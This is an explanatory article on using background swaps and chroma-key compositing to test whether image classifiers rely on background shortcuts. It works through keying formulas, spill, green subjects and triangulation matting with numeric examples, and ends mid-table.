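# Swapping backgrounds to test whether vision models rely on them: chroma-key compositing as a counterfactual test

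## Background shortcuts and the idea of swapping the background

Background swapping tests whether a computer vision model recognises a thing by the thing itself or by the scene around it. The tester separates a person, animal or object from its surroundings, places it on a different scene, and checks whether the model's answer changes. The method borrows from chroma keying, in which a film crew shoots an actor in front of a screen of a single colour, usually green or blue, and software replaces everything in that colour with another picture.

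*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) illustrates the problem with photographs of cows tagged by Clarifai, a commercial image-tagging service. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, along with "pasture" and "grass". For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For another beach photograph, the most specific label it gave the animal was "mammal".

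The cow is the subject, meaning the person, animal or object the model is asked about (many papers call it the foreground). The background is everything else in the frame. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) defines the split with a mask *m* that is 1 at subject pixels and 0 elsewhere. The subject is the image multiplied by *m*, and the background is the image multiplied by 1 − *m*.

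A background shortcut is a model's use of the scene around a subject to identify the subject, when the link between the two may not hold in new images. Cows do stand on grass more often than on sand, so grass is real evidence when the animal is small or half hidden. The problem arises when the model relies on the grass where it should use the cow's shape. The background can also produce a wrong label when there is no animal at all. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) mention in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that a network may label a lush, empty hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

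### Why ordinary test accuracy misses the shortcut

Developers usually split one large collection of photographs at random into a training set and a test set. If nine in ten cows in the training set stand on grass, about nine in ten in the test set will too. A model that has learned "grass means cow" can then score nearly as well as one that has learned what a cow looks like.

In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes changed corners. Rules based on shape, size or position all fit the original arrangement, so scores on such pictures could not show which rule the network had learned.

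Background alone also predicts most labels in Waterbirds, a widely used set of bird cut-outs on land or water scenes. Roder and Schweighofer count 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land in its training images. A classifier that used only the background would label 4,555 of these 4,795 images correctly, or 95%. It would also score 95% on any test set with the same mix, while getting every landbird on water and every waterbird on land wrong.

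Beery and colleagues measured something similar with fixed, motion-triggered wildlife cameras. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations, then tested it on pictures taken at those locations on different days and at nine new locations. Its error rate was 19% at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones, a gap that testing only at familiar locations would have missed. But a new location changes the lighting and often the camera as well as the background, so the higher error rate does not show that the background was the cause.

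Newer and larger models still rely on context. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested five families of current models, which scored 5 to 11 percentage points lower when objects appeared alongside unusual ones, such as a skateboard with a cat instead of a person. The gap was smaller for larger models but did not disappear. That study concerns neighbouring objects more than scenery, but *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) also summarises work on scenes, in which vision-language models (models that take images and text together) recognised objects less well in unexpected scenes and reported expected objects that were not there.

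### Changing only the background

A tester wants to know whether the model's answer would change if only the background changed. The cow photographs cannot settle this counterfactual question, because they also differ in the cow, its pose, its distance from the camera and the lighting. Any of these differences might explain why the model failed to label the beach cow correctly.

To test whether a model relies on the background, a tester needs images of the same cow, in the same pose and at the same size, once on grass and once on sand. Two such images form a counterfactual pair, which is meant to differ only in the background so that the tester can trace a changed answer to it. However, cutting and pasting leave marks of their own, such as a hard outline, a missing shadow or sunlight from the wrong side. Careful testers therefore compare one composite (a cut-out laid over a new background)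 with another, and not with the untouched photograph. For instance, *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) defines the background gap as the accuracy on composites with same-class backgrounds minus the accuracy on composites with backgrounds from random classes.

A swap can also show whether a model's wrong answers match the new background. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) used clips in which a person performing one action appears on the background of another, such as eating ice cream on a basketball court. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, chose from 400 action labels. It picked the person's action in 4% of the clips and the background's action in 15%. Most of its answers matched neither, so the clips were hard for it regardless of the background's influence, and it received only one frame of each. A ragged outline around the person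 could also cause errors, but those errors would be unlikely to match the background's action so often.

### What blanking leaves open

Two simpler tests need no new background. A tester can blank out either the subject or the scene and see what the model predicts from the other.

Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) did both in *Time for a Background Check!*, an early study of 32 networks. They covered the subject with a white patch in 31,801 photographs from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, where random guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time. Their baseline network, ResNet-18, still classified 0.9% of the images correctly. A much larger network, trained on far more data, classified 5.9% correctly.

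Later figures are higher. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) removed the subject and filled the hole with plausible scenery, and six representative models then averaged 13.3%. The filling may have helped, since a white patch looks out of place in a field, but the two studies also used different models and images.

Success on an empty scene shows that the model has learned a clue in the scene, but not that it relies on the clue when the subject is visible. A person who saw an empty pasture might also guess "cow". Sehwag and colleagues acknowledged that the network might be making sensible use of context or exploiting a bias in the data. They also noticed that some images still contained the subject, because annotators had marked only some of the ants and the patch left the others visible.

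Blanking out the scene has a different problem. A model always receives a full rectangle of pixels, so plain white is a background too. On Pascal VOC 2012, another image benchmark, Sehwag and colleagues measured 95% accuracy on the original photographs, 75% with white behind the subject and 46% with a texture behind it. If both replacements simply removed the background, the last two numbers should have been close.

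Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied this effect in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* by blacking out small squares of ImageNet photographs. The predictions of a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, as though it were classifying the pattern of black squares. Vision transformers process an image as separate patches, so the tester can leave patches out altogether, which largely removed the problem. What replaces the missing pixels does not always matter so much. Bersch and colleagues found a loss of roughly 12 to 16 points, with little difference between black, white and random noise.

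Even a clean loss of that kind could mean either that the model lost a helpful cue or that it couldn't manage without one. Zhou and colleagues show how much a background cue can help. When they gave an action classifier only the segmented person, its accuracy on ordinary clips fell from 50% to 23%, while its accuracy at naming the person's action in the mismatched clips rose from 10% to 23%.

In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues used a gentler method than blanking. They added random noise to the subject or to the background and compared the damage. Noise only weakens the evidence from a region, whereas a swap replaces it with contrary evidence. Bersch and colleagues pasted subjects onto backgrounds increasingly distant from the subject's own class, measuring distance by how trained classifiers arrange the classes internally. Across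 35 models, accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points between the nearest backgrounds and the farthest. The images in both groups are composites, so pasting alone cannot explain the fall.

### Three ways to obtain a composite

To swap the background, a tester can film the subject in front of a coloured screen, cut it out of an existing photograph with a mask, or have an image generator redraw the scene around it.

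Chroma keying is the only one of these methods in which the photographer plans the separation before taking the picture. The photographer also chooses the pose, light and camera distance, and the software uses the known screen colour to split each pixel into a share of subject and a share of screen. Teoh, Patidar and colleagues (2024) filmed robot arms this way in *Green Screen Augmentation Enables Scene Generalisation in Robotic Manipulation*. They moved small items into a green area and carried green cloth to things they couldn't move, such as ovens. They were making training data rather than a test set, but the technique for separating subject from background is the same. Keying and replacing the background took 0.009 seconds per frame, against 2.5 seconds for a pipeline that located the objects with one set of models and redrew the rest with another.

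Chroma keying requires putting a screen behind the subject, so it can't be used on photographs already taken without one, and it is impractical for subjects such as whales. The settings also need attention. Teoh and colleagues chose the key colour (the screen colour that the software removes) and its tolerances separately for each task. In *Fast Training Data Acquisition for Object Detection and Segmentation*, Pöllabauer, Knauthe and colleagues (2024) list common problems with green screens, including green objects, screen colour bleeding onto the subject and fuzzy borders. Pasting also removes the shadows that tie an object to its surroundings. Even so, Pöllabauer, Knauthe and colleagues needed only about a minute of smartphone video per object and no hand-drawn outlines.

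Most published test sets, including ImageNet-9 by Xiao and colleagues, use masks to do what chroma-keying does, without a physical screen. The main advantage is scale, because the photographs and their labels already exist. Bersch and colleagues had 12,321 cut-out objects and 1,137 backgrounds, which allow some 14 million pairings. They used nearly one million composites, which took about three and a half hours to produce on an ordinary processor.

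The tester gives up control over how the subject was lit and framed. The accuracy of the outline also depends on the person or program that drew it. Moayeri and colleagues hired online workers to draw masks, required them to pass two qualification tests, and included images with known answers to check their work. On those checks, the workers' masks overlapped the reference masks by 0.745 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. If the emptied scene is to serve as a background, the hole left by the subject must also be filled carefully. Bersch and colleagues found that automatic filling often left repeated textures or remnants of the object, so they supervised the filling by hand and inspected every result.

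Image generators offer the widest choice of scenes, since a user can describe one in a sentence, and they can add matching light and shadow. They usually still need a mask. The survey *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026) describes the usual sequence: the software reads the instruction, finds the subject, inverts its mask to obtain the background, and redraws that region.

A generator that replaces the background can also change the subject. If a cow's face changes along with the field, the two images no longer differ only in the background. Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024), in *ObjectCompose*, report that an earlier generator-based method distorted the objects it was supposed to preserve. Their own method guides the generator with a mask, which limited the images they could use. They began with 30,000 and discarded half because the border between subject and background was unclear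 (a mountain tent, for example, may have the mountain behind it). From the rest, they kept the 5,505 for which the automatic mask was very accurate. This selection favours subjects that are easy to cut out. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) documents drift in a subject's identity after a single edit to the subject, such as a change of expression, and more drift as edits accumulate.

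### When subject and background share features

Each route depends on some difference between the subject and what is behind it, and three kinds of resemblance cause problems. If the subject shares the screen's colour, as a presenter in a green jacket does, the software removes part of the subject along with the screen. If the subject resembles its new background, like a white dog on snow, it may be hard to see, and the model can then fail without having taken a shortcut. If the subject keeps traces of its old background, such as a green tinge along its edges or blades of grass between its legs, those traces can give the model clues about the old scene.

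## How a coloured screen produces a cut-out

Chroma-keying software splits an image into subject and screen. Most pixels belong entirely to one or the other, but those along the outline are harder to separate because they can contain both. A strand of hair may be narrower than a pixel, and a moving hand may blur across several. If the software separates these mixed pixels badly, some of the screen remains with the subject in every new scene.

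The software produces a matte, a map that gives each pixel a number called alpha (α), from 0 (all background) to 1 (all subject). The cut-out consists of the subject's pixels and their matte.

### Three equations and four unknowns

A digital image records each pixel as three numbers for red, green and blue, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The matting equation describes a pixel of a subject in front of a coloured screen:

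*p* = *s* + (1 − α)*k*

Here *p* is the colour the camera observed, with components (*R*, *G*, *B*), and *k* is the colour of the screen. The subject's contribution is *s*, its colour already multiplied by alpha, so a pixel that is half hair contains half the hair's full colour. Once the software has *s* and α, it can put any new background colour *b* in place of the screen:

composite = *s* + (1 − α)*b*

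The matting equation holds separately for red, green and blue, which gives three equations in four unknowns, α and the three components of *s*. With one screen, the equations therefore have infinitely many solutions.

Suppose the screen is pure green, (0, 1, 0), and the camera records a mid-grey pixel, (0.4, 0.4, 0.4). The pixel could show an opaque grey object with an alpha of 1, or a translucent purple film with an alpha of 0.6 and *s* = (0.4, 0, 0.4). In the second case, the film supplies the red and blue, and the screen behind it supplies all the green. Every alpha from 0.6 to 1 is physically possible. Below 0.6, the screen alone would contribute more green than the pixel contains.

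An ordinary photograph is harder still, because the background colour at each pixel is also unknown, bringing the total to seven unknowns. As Aksoy, Aydın and Pollefeys (2017) point out in *Information-Flow Matting*, six remain even after the software has found alpha, with only three equations to solve for them. Programs for ordinary photographs typically require the user to supply a trimap, a rough map of definite subject, definite background and the uncertain strip between them. A screen of known colour removes three of the seven unknowns, leaving four for the three equations. A second shot against a different screen can resolve the remaining ambiguity, but only if the subject keeps perfectly still.

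### What the software assumes about the subject

With a single screen, the software reaches one answer by assuming something about the subject's colours. The simplest assumption for a green screen is that the subject contains no green. All the green in a pixel must then come from the screen, so α = 1 − *G*/*G*ₖ, where *G*ₖ is the screen's green value. Guerzhoy's lecture slides *Matting and Compositing* describe the blue-screen version and its drawbacks. The assumption rules out white, grey and pastel subjects, and the new background shows through an actor's blue eyes. In the grey example above, the green-screen version gives the lowest possible alpha, 0.6, and turns an opaque jacket into a translucent purple one.

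Petro Vlahos, an engineer who received a technical Academy Award in 1995, built his systems on a looser assumption. For a blue screen, it is that the subject's blue is at most *a*₂ times its green, where *a*₂ is a setting that usually lies between 0.5 and 1.5. His formula, from a 1971 patent, is α = 1 − *a*₁(*B* − *a*₂*G*). For a green screen, blue and green change places:

α = 1 − *a*₁(*G* − *a*₂*B*)

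The software clamps the result, so anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1.

The subtraction separates the subject from the screen. Both contribute to *G* − *a*₂*B*, but if the subject's green is exactly *a*₂ times its blue, its contribution cancels out. The screen's contribution remains and shrinks in proportion as the subject covers more of the pixel. The setting *a*₁ scales the result so that bare screen gets an alpha of 0, which requires *a*₁ = 1/(*G*ₖ − *a*₂*B*ₖ). With *a*₂ at 1, *a*₁ is 1 for a pure green screen and 2 for a duller screen of (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). Leaving *a*₁ at 1 for the duller screen would give its bare areas an alpha of 0.5.

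Greys, including black and white, key well because their red, green and blue are equal, so the subject's part cancels when *a*₂ is 1. Skin is far from grey, but it also keys well because its green and blue are nearly equal. A common approximation gives skin the colour (*d*, *d*/2, *d*/2), where a larger *d* means lighter skin. Real skin can differ a little from that ratio. For example, a cheek of (0.8, 0.5, 0.4) would get an alpha of 0.9, and the operator could bring it back to 1 by raising *a*₂ to 1.25.

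Other colours cause errors. Blue jeans with the colour (0.2, 0.3, 0.6) have less green than blue, so the formula gives an alpha of 1.3, which the software clamps to the correct value of 1. Clamping doesn't help along the edge, where a pixel half covered by the jeans is (0.1, 0.65, 0.3) and gets an alpha of 0.65 instead of 0.5.

A yellow raincoat of (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) comes out much worse, with an alpha of 0.3 across the whole garment. Vlahos's 1978 patent dealt with such colours by comparing the screen's primary with an adjustable mix of the larger and smaller of the other two. On a green screen, comparing green with the larger of red and blue makes the raincoat opaque. But it also raises the alpha of a pixel half covered by skin of (0.8, 0.4, 0.4) from the correct 0.5 to 0.7. The operator therefore has to choose a mix that suits the subject, and neither version makes a green jacket fully opaque.

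The last step removes leftover green. If a pixel's green value *G* exceeds *a*₂ times its blue value *B*, the software lowers *G* to *a*₂*B*.

### Three pixels on a white background

The table shows the process for three pixels, with *a*₁ = *a*₂ = 1, a screen colour of (0, 1, 0) and a new background of white, (1, 1, 1).

| Pixel | Observed colour | Alpha | Colour after limiting green | Composite on white |
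|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey jacket | (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) | 1 | (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) |
| Bare screen | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Hair covering half the pixel | (0.2, 0.7, 0.2) | 0.5 | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) |

The jacket stays as it was, and the screen becomes white. The hair is the same grey as the jacket, so half a pixel of it contributes 0.2 to each colour. Half a pixel of white adds 0.5, for a total of 0.7. A camera would record the same total if the person really stood in front of a white wall.

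Without the limit on green, the hair pixel would come out as (0.7, 1.2, 0.7), which a display would show as pale green. A row of such pixels makes the green fringe often seen in poorly made composites. A mask that allows only 0 or 1 either keeps the whole pixel, including the green, or deletes the hair.

With a pure green screen, limiting the green has the same effect here as subtracting the screen's share, (1 − α)*k*. A real screen also contains some red and blue, which limiting the green doesn't remove, so the software needs to subtract the screen's share from all three colour channels.

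### Spill

Spill is coloured light that reflects off the screen and tints the subject. The green in the hair pixel is different because it comes from the screen itself, visible past the hair. A jacket with spill is opaque but slightly green, and the matting equation has no term for this tint.

Suppose spill changes the grey jacket from (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.5, 0.4). The formula then gives an alpha of 0.9. Limiting the green restores the grey, but the jacket remains one-tenth transparent. On a white background it becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), while on black it stays at (0.4, 0.4, 0.4). The two composites would then differ in the jacket as well as the background, so they would not be a valid counterfactual pair.

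Operators usually repair this by making nearly opaque pixels fully opaque. In *MatAnyone*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) keyed a large collection of stock footage with Keylight, a commercial keying program, and made pixels with alpha above 80% fully opaque and those below 20% fully transparent. That would fix the jacket but also erase any strand of hair that covers less than a fifth of a pixel.

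Removing the tint can damage colours that belong to the subject. Aksoy, Aydın and colleagues (2016), in *Interactive High-Quality Green-Screen Keying via Color Unmixing*, report that commercial tools suppress the screen colour everywhere in the frame, which often distorts similar colours on the subject. They also show that software can struggle to recognise spill. In one of their shots, light from the screen had turned nearly all of an actor's white robe greenish. An automatic method for finding the main colours in the image labelled the robe greenish no matter how many colours it looked for, whereas a person could mark one of the few patches that were still white.

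The same researchers measured how much this kind of human help matters. They placed computer-generated figures over real green-screen footage, so that they knew the correct colours and alpha values, and keyed the clips with three commercial tools. On one fast-moving clip, a tool called Primatte had a root-mean-square alpha error of about 0.18 with minimal adjustment and about 0.025 after a professional artist had worked on it. The artist needed nearly two hours with each tool. But a better matte did not guarantee better colours. On the same clip, the artist's adjustments to another tool, IBK, greatly reduced its alpha error but increased its colour error by almost half.

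In a background test, errors in colour matter as well as errors in the matte, because a green tinge can remain even when every alpha value is correct.

### Shadows and uneven lighting

A subject also changes the screen behind it. Dröge, Plack and colleagues (2025), in *Capture Stage Environments*, add two terms to the matting equation to describe what happens in a real studio:

*I* = α*F* + (1 − α)(*B* + δ(*F*)) + ε

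In this version, *I* is the observed colour, *F* is the subject's colour before multiplication by alpha, and *B* is the colour of the empty background. The term δ(*F*) represents shadows, reflections and colour that the subject casts on the background, and ε represents camera noise.

Where the actor's shadow reduces the screen's green from 1 to 0.6, the formula gives an alpha of 0.4, and limiting the green leaves the patch black. In the composite, the patch becomes a 40% opaque black layer, which looks like a natural grey shadow over a white floor. Film-makers often want this shadow. But a dim corner of the screen produces the same grey patch, and the formula cannot distinguish the two because it uses only the pixel's colour. A tester who missed the dim corner would add a faint smudge to every new scene.

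The quality of the cut-out depends heavily on the value the software uses for the screen colour. Yang and colleagues read it from the upper-left pixel of each frame, which is quick but ignores differences in lighting across the screen. *Beyond Code and Pixels* (2026) uses a more careful estimate in a system that generates presentation slides. An image generator draws the illustrations on a background meant to be one colour, but its colour and lighting can vary. The software therefore takes the median colour of a 12-pixel band around the border, then sets its tolerances based on how much the band's colours vary.

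A single estimate still applies one screen colour to the whole frame. Photographing the empty screen first gives a separate value of *k* for each pixel. This corrects for a permanently dim corner but not for the shadows and reflections that appear once the subject steps in. Dröge and colleagues recommend matt surfaces and carpet instead of a glossy floor to reduce reflections. They also advise spreading out the lights, since fine hair can disappear in front of a bright lamp. They found no studio arrangement that removes soft shadows, which they leave to software.

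These problems can make keying slow. August (2026) notes in *CorridorKey Is What You Get When Artists Make AI Tools* that professional results often need tedious frame-by-frame touch-up. The artist who worked with Aksoy and colleagues spent nine hours on four test shots with the commercial tools and estimated that fixing the remaining problems would take another twelve.

### Learned keying

A colour rule sets each pixel's alpha from that pixel's colour alone, so two pixels of the same colour get the same alpha, even if one is in the middle of a jacket and the other is in the gap between an arm and the body. Learned matting replaces the rule with a neural network trained on images with known mattes. The network also uses the surrounding image, so the shape of a shoulder or the texture of hair can help it estimate the alpha of an ambiguous pixel.

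Some of these networks work without a coloured screen. With MatAnyone, the user marks a person in the first frame of a video, and the network produces a matte for every frame. Green screens are still important in training it, because accurate video mattes are extremely difficult to draw by hand. Yang and colleagues made their training mattes by keying green-screen footage, and list the errors this introduced. Reflections of the screen in a pair of glasses became holes, and shadows and greenish colours on the subject produced patchy alpha values.

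A matting network can learn those errors from its training data. Yang and colleagues found similar faults in VideoMatte240K, an older and widely used training set, and a network trained on it produced holes in sunglasses. They checked their own mattes by hand, discarded the faulty ones and kept 826 subjects. Training on this set removed the holes. A tester who uses learned matting to avoid the weaknesses of a colour rule may still get the same errors if the network's training data contained them.

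*CineMatte* (2026) creates training mattes differently, using a studio with LED screens for walls. The actor stands still while the wall alternates between a realistic scene and plain green. Human experts make a matte from the green frame, and the dataset pairs it with the frame that shows the scene. This gives real photographs with accurate mattes, but the dataset is small, with 500 images and 30 clips of about ten seconds each.

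Other networks are designed specifically for green screens. Pueringer's *CorridorKey* (2026), released in March by a member of the visual-effects group Corridor Digital, takes a green-screen frame and a rough black-and-white mask of the subject. For every pixel, it predicts alpha and the subject's colour as it would look without the screen. These are the four unknowns in the matting equation. The network estimates them from patterns it learned in training, whereas Vlahos's formula relied on a fixed relation between green and blue.

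The rough mask still affects the result. According to Pueringer, the network is very good at filling in detail that the mask leaves out, but worse at removing unwanted areas when the mask is too large. The program also keeps an optional conventional spill filter. August was impressed by the results in the demonstration video, and commercial software soon adopted the network. Digital Production reported in *Beeble adds CorridorKey green screen model* (2026) that, by April 2026, users of an online background-removal service could choose between CorridorKey and MatAnyone.

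Learned matting can fail in settings that differ from its training data. Dröge and colleagues found that common methods performed poorly in their own studio, a ring of 40 cameras and 46 lights. They gave one network a picture of the empty studio as an extra input and trained it further on 41 images in which someone had roughly marked its mistakes. Its total alpha error fell by about three-quarters. The comparison used only 14 reference mattes, which another matting network had made using hand-drawn trimaps, but it suggests that a few corrections from the setting where a network will be used can greatly reduce its error.

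CorridorKey and MatAnyone produce a cut-out that a tester can reuse on any background. Newer generative systems adapt the subject to its surroundings. *FreeCHROMA* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a video generator that takes a masked subject and one to three pictures of a place, then creates the new background while adjusting the lighting on the subject. During training, the researchers altered the lighting on the subject in the input but not in the target video, so that the generator could not succeed by copying the subject's pixels. Relighting the subject makes film scenes more convincing, but it also makes the method unsuitable for counterfactual pairs.

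## When clothing or the object matches the screen colour

A colour keyer makes a green jacket partly transparent, so each new background shows through it and the subject changes along with the scene.

### Why the formula makes a green jacket transparent

Suppose an opaque jacket has the colour (0.2, 0.7, 0.2). The half-covered hair pixel in the earlier example had the same observed colour, so a rule based only on colour must give both the same alpha. Vlahos's formula gives 1 − (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.5, which is correct for the hair, but the jacket should have an alpha of 1. Limiting the green then turns both pixels into (0.2, 0.2, 0.2).

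The jacket becomes (0.7, 0.7, 0.7), a light grey, on a white background and stays at (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), nearly black, on a black one. A real jacket would be (0.2, 0.7, 0.2) on both backgrounds. A patterned background would also show through at half strength, so a brick wall would appear across the wearer's chest.

The damage depends on how much a colour's green value exceeds its blue value. The table shows the results of the same formula for four opaque subjects, with a pure green screen and both settings at 1.

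| Subject | True colour | Alpha | Composite on white | Composite on black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green jacket | (0.2, 0.7, 0.2) | 0.5 | (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) |
| Dark green uniform | (0.2, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.8 | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.1, 0.1) |
| Leaf-green frog | (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 0.5 | (0.8, 0.6, 0.6) | (0.3, 0.1, 0.1) |
| Teal scarf | (0.1, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 | (0.1, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.5, 0.5) |

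The frog turns pink on white and dark red on black. The scarf survives because its green and blue are equal.

The same thing happens with real footage. For *Magenta Green Screen* (2023), Smirnov, Yu and colleagues filmed a performer in a green dress against a green screen. An automatic keyer in Nuke, a professional compositing program, made the dress "significantly transparent". They add that manual keying could certainly have succeeded.

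### How a damaged subject distorts the results

If the jacket is light grey in one image and nearly black in the other, the two images are no longer a counterfactual pair. A model may give a wrong answer because the subject is damaged, and the tester will record the error as reliance on the background.

Comparing one composite with another does not always remove this error. On a leaf of (0.2, 0.5, 0.1), the half-transparent frog becomes (0.4, 0.35, 0.15), a muddy olive that a real frog might have. On sand of (0.8, 0.7, 0.5), it becomes (0.7, 0.45, 0.35), a pinkish brown. A model that used only the pixels inside the frog's outline could therefore do better on leaves. If it labelled 90% of green subjects correctly on backgrounds from their own class and 60% on random ones, and green subjects made up a tenth of the test set, they would add 3 points to the overall background gap, even though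 the model used no pixels outside their outlines.

Discarding bad cut-outs from a test set removes green frogs, plants and some uniforms far more often than grey cats. Wu and colleagues used the same policy on their video generator's training data, rejecting clips with unstable masks.

In a hypothetical test set with ten classes of 100 images each, frogs and potted plants are the two green classes. If the tester discards 60 images from each of these, their share of the test set falls from 20% to 9%. If the background gap is 30 points for the green classes and 10 for the others, the overall gap falls from 14 points to about 12, although the model has not changed. The remaining frogs will mostly be brown, so the separate score for frogs is also measured on a different group of animals. That score is less certain too, because at an accuracy of 80%, the standard error grows from 4 points with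 100 images to about 6 with 40.

A tester should therefore report how many images of each class failed, and try to key or film them again before excluding them.

### Adjusting the key

Loosening the key can save some of the jacket, but it also leaves more of the screen. In *Improving Learning Effectiveness For Object Detection and Classification in Cluttered Backgrounds*, Varatharasan, Shin and colleagues (2020) encountered this trade-off while making training images of aeroplanes. A segmentation network, which labels each pixel by the object it belongs to, found the aeroplane. Their software painted everything else dark green, and a keyer then removed the green. For each pixel, the keyer subtracted green from red and green from blue, added a fixed offset to each result, replaced negative values with zero, and used the sum to set alpha. The researchers chose an offset of 0.2 by trial and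 error, because lower values removed parts of the aeroplane and higher values left some green pixels.

No offset would work for the green jacket. The jacket's green value is 0.5 higher than its red and blue values, while the painted background's green value is only 0.39 higher, so any offset large enough to keep part of the jacket would also keep the whole background. The keying step could have been skipped here, because the network's mask had already separated the subject from its surroundings.

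With Vlahos's formula, an operator could make every pixel with an alpha of 0.5 or more fully opaque. This would make the jacket solid, but it would also make pixels half covered by hair opaque, leaving a fringe of green from the screen. Limiting the green would darken the fringe and turn the jacket grey.

A human operator can do better by using position as well as colour. The middle of a jacket is opaque whatever its colour, so the operator can mark that area and set its alpha to 1. When heavy spill made actors transparent, Aksoy and colleagues similarly raised alpha to 1 across the affected layer, except at its edges. They warn that this works less well when the screen tints a material that is truly transparent.

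Their own keying method also handles similar colours better than a fixed formula. The user draws a short line over each main colour in the shot, and the software models every pixel as a mixture of those colours. The problem pixel could be pure jacket green or half hair and half screen, and both may fit equally well. The software therefore estimates which colours are present in each small region, favouring fewer colours, and the user can correct its choice. In a test on 480 artificial mixtures, the method separated colours until they became hard for a person to tell apart.

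*A Delaunay Keyer for Colorspace-Local Matte Extraction and Spill Suppression* (Criddle, Holladay and Egbert, 2026) describes a keyer in which the operator picks sample colours, usually 20 to 40, and sets the alpha for each. The software interpolates between them. This finer control helps when the jacket and the screen are slightly different greens. But each pixel's alpha still depends only on its colour, so a jacket pixel and a hair pixel of the same colour would still receive the same alpha.

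### Reflective and transparent objects

A shiny object can match a green screen by reflecting it, even if the object isn't green. A patch of a polished kettle that reflects the screen might have the colour (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The formula gives that patch an alpha of 0.3, so the new background partly shows through the metal. Pöllabauer and colleagues list metallic, transparent and bright objects among the subjects that green screens work poorly for. In their recordings, light from the green cloth also produced a halo around the edges of objects.

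Coloured glass causes a different problem, because the matting equation uses one alpha for all three colours. Suppose a green bottle lets through 80% of green light and 10% of red and blue. In front of a pure green screen, it appears as (0, 0.8, 0) if we ignore reflections. The formula gives it an alpha of 0.2, and limiting the green leaves its own colour black. On a white background, the composite bottle is therefore pale grey, (0.8, 0.8, 0.8), whereas a real one would be green, (0.1, 0.8, 0.1).

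Smirnov and colleagues dealt with this by predicting a separate alpha for each colour. They trained a network on footage of the performers and their bottles in silhouette against white, which gave a subtle improvement. Even a perfect matte would leave out refraction, the bending of light that distorts the scene behind a bottle.

Transparent subjects also complicate counterfactual pairs. A real glass looks different on grass and on sand, so the pixels inside its outline should change with the background. A tester who wants the subject's pixels to stay fixed needs opaque objects.

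### Checking cut-outs on black and white

A tester can find most holes by placing each cut-out on plain black and on plain white. The black composite contains only the subject's contribution, *s*, and the white composite is *s* + (1 − α). Subtracting the black composite from the white one leaves 1 − α in every channel, which is 0 for an intact jacket and 0.5 for the damaged one. The check uses finished images, so it also catches errors from later steps such as resizing.

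The tester then needs an outline of the subject that does not come from the keyer. If the keyer has removed a green sleeve completely, an outline based on its matte will also omit the sleeve, and the check will miss the error. A person can draw the outline on the original frame, or a separate segmentation program can supply it. The tester ignores a narrow band along the edge, where hair and blur produce genuine partial values. Elsewhere inside an opaque subject, any difference larger than a rounding error indicates a hole. Outside the outline, the difference should be 1, and a lower value means some of the screen or a shadow remains.

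This check does not detect lost colour. If an operator makes the jacket opaque but still limits its green, the jacket becomes (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) on both backgrounds and passes. Comparing the black composite with the original frame, inside the same outline, shows that 0.5 of green is missing. Small differences may come only from removing spill.

It is best to do all this before running the model, so that its answers cannot influence which images the tester repairs or excludes.

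### Changing the screen colour

The simplest remedy is to film green subjects in front of a blue screen. The blue version of the formula compares blue with green, and the jacket has much less blue than green, so its alpha comes out at 1.5. The software clamps this to 1, and the jacket keeps its colour.

The key is less accurate at the edges of the green jacket. A pixel half covered by the jacket appears as (0.1, 0.35, 0.6) in front of pure blue. The formula gives it an alpha of 0.75 instead of 0.5, and limiting the blue produces a slight teal fringe. The operator can reduce this error by adjusting the settings, as with blue jeans on a green screen.

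Blue screens fail on blue subjects. Jeans with an RGB colour of (0.2, 0.3, 0.6) would get an alpha of 0.7, and a parrot with green and blue feathers would lose part of its body on either a green or a blue screen. Blue screens also lose some detail, because most camera sensors have twice as many green pixels as blue ones.

Using a blue screen only for green subjects adds another difference between classes, because frogs would have traces of blue along their edges and cats would have traces of green. If developers also trained a model on these images, it could learn to use those traces to tell the classes apart. Filming some frogs and cats in front of both screens would show whether the screen colour affects the results.

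### Filming against two screens

Two shots of the same subject against different screens remove the need to assume anything about its colours. This method is known as triangulation matting. The subject's contribution *s* is the same in both shots, so subtracting one matting equation from the other eliminates it:

α = 1 − (difference between the shots) ÷ (difference between the screens)

The table uses a pure green screen, (0, 1, 0), and a pure blue one, (0, 0, 1). Subtracting the blue screen's values from the green screen's gives (0, 1, −1).

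| Pixel | On green | On blue | Difference | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green jacket | (0.2, 0.7, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.7, 0.2) | (0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Half-covered hair | (0.2, 0.7, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.7) | (0, 0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 |

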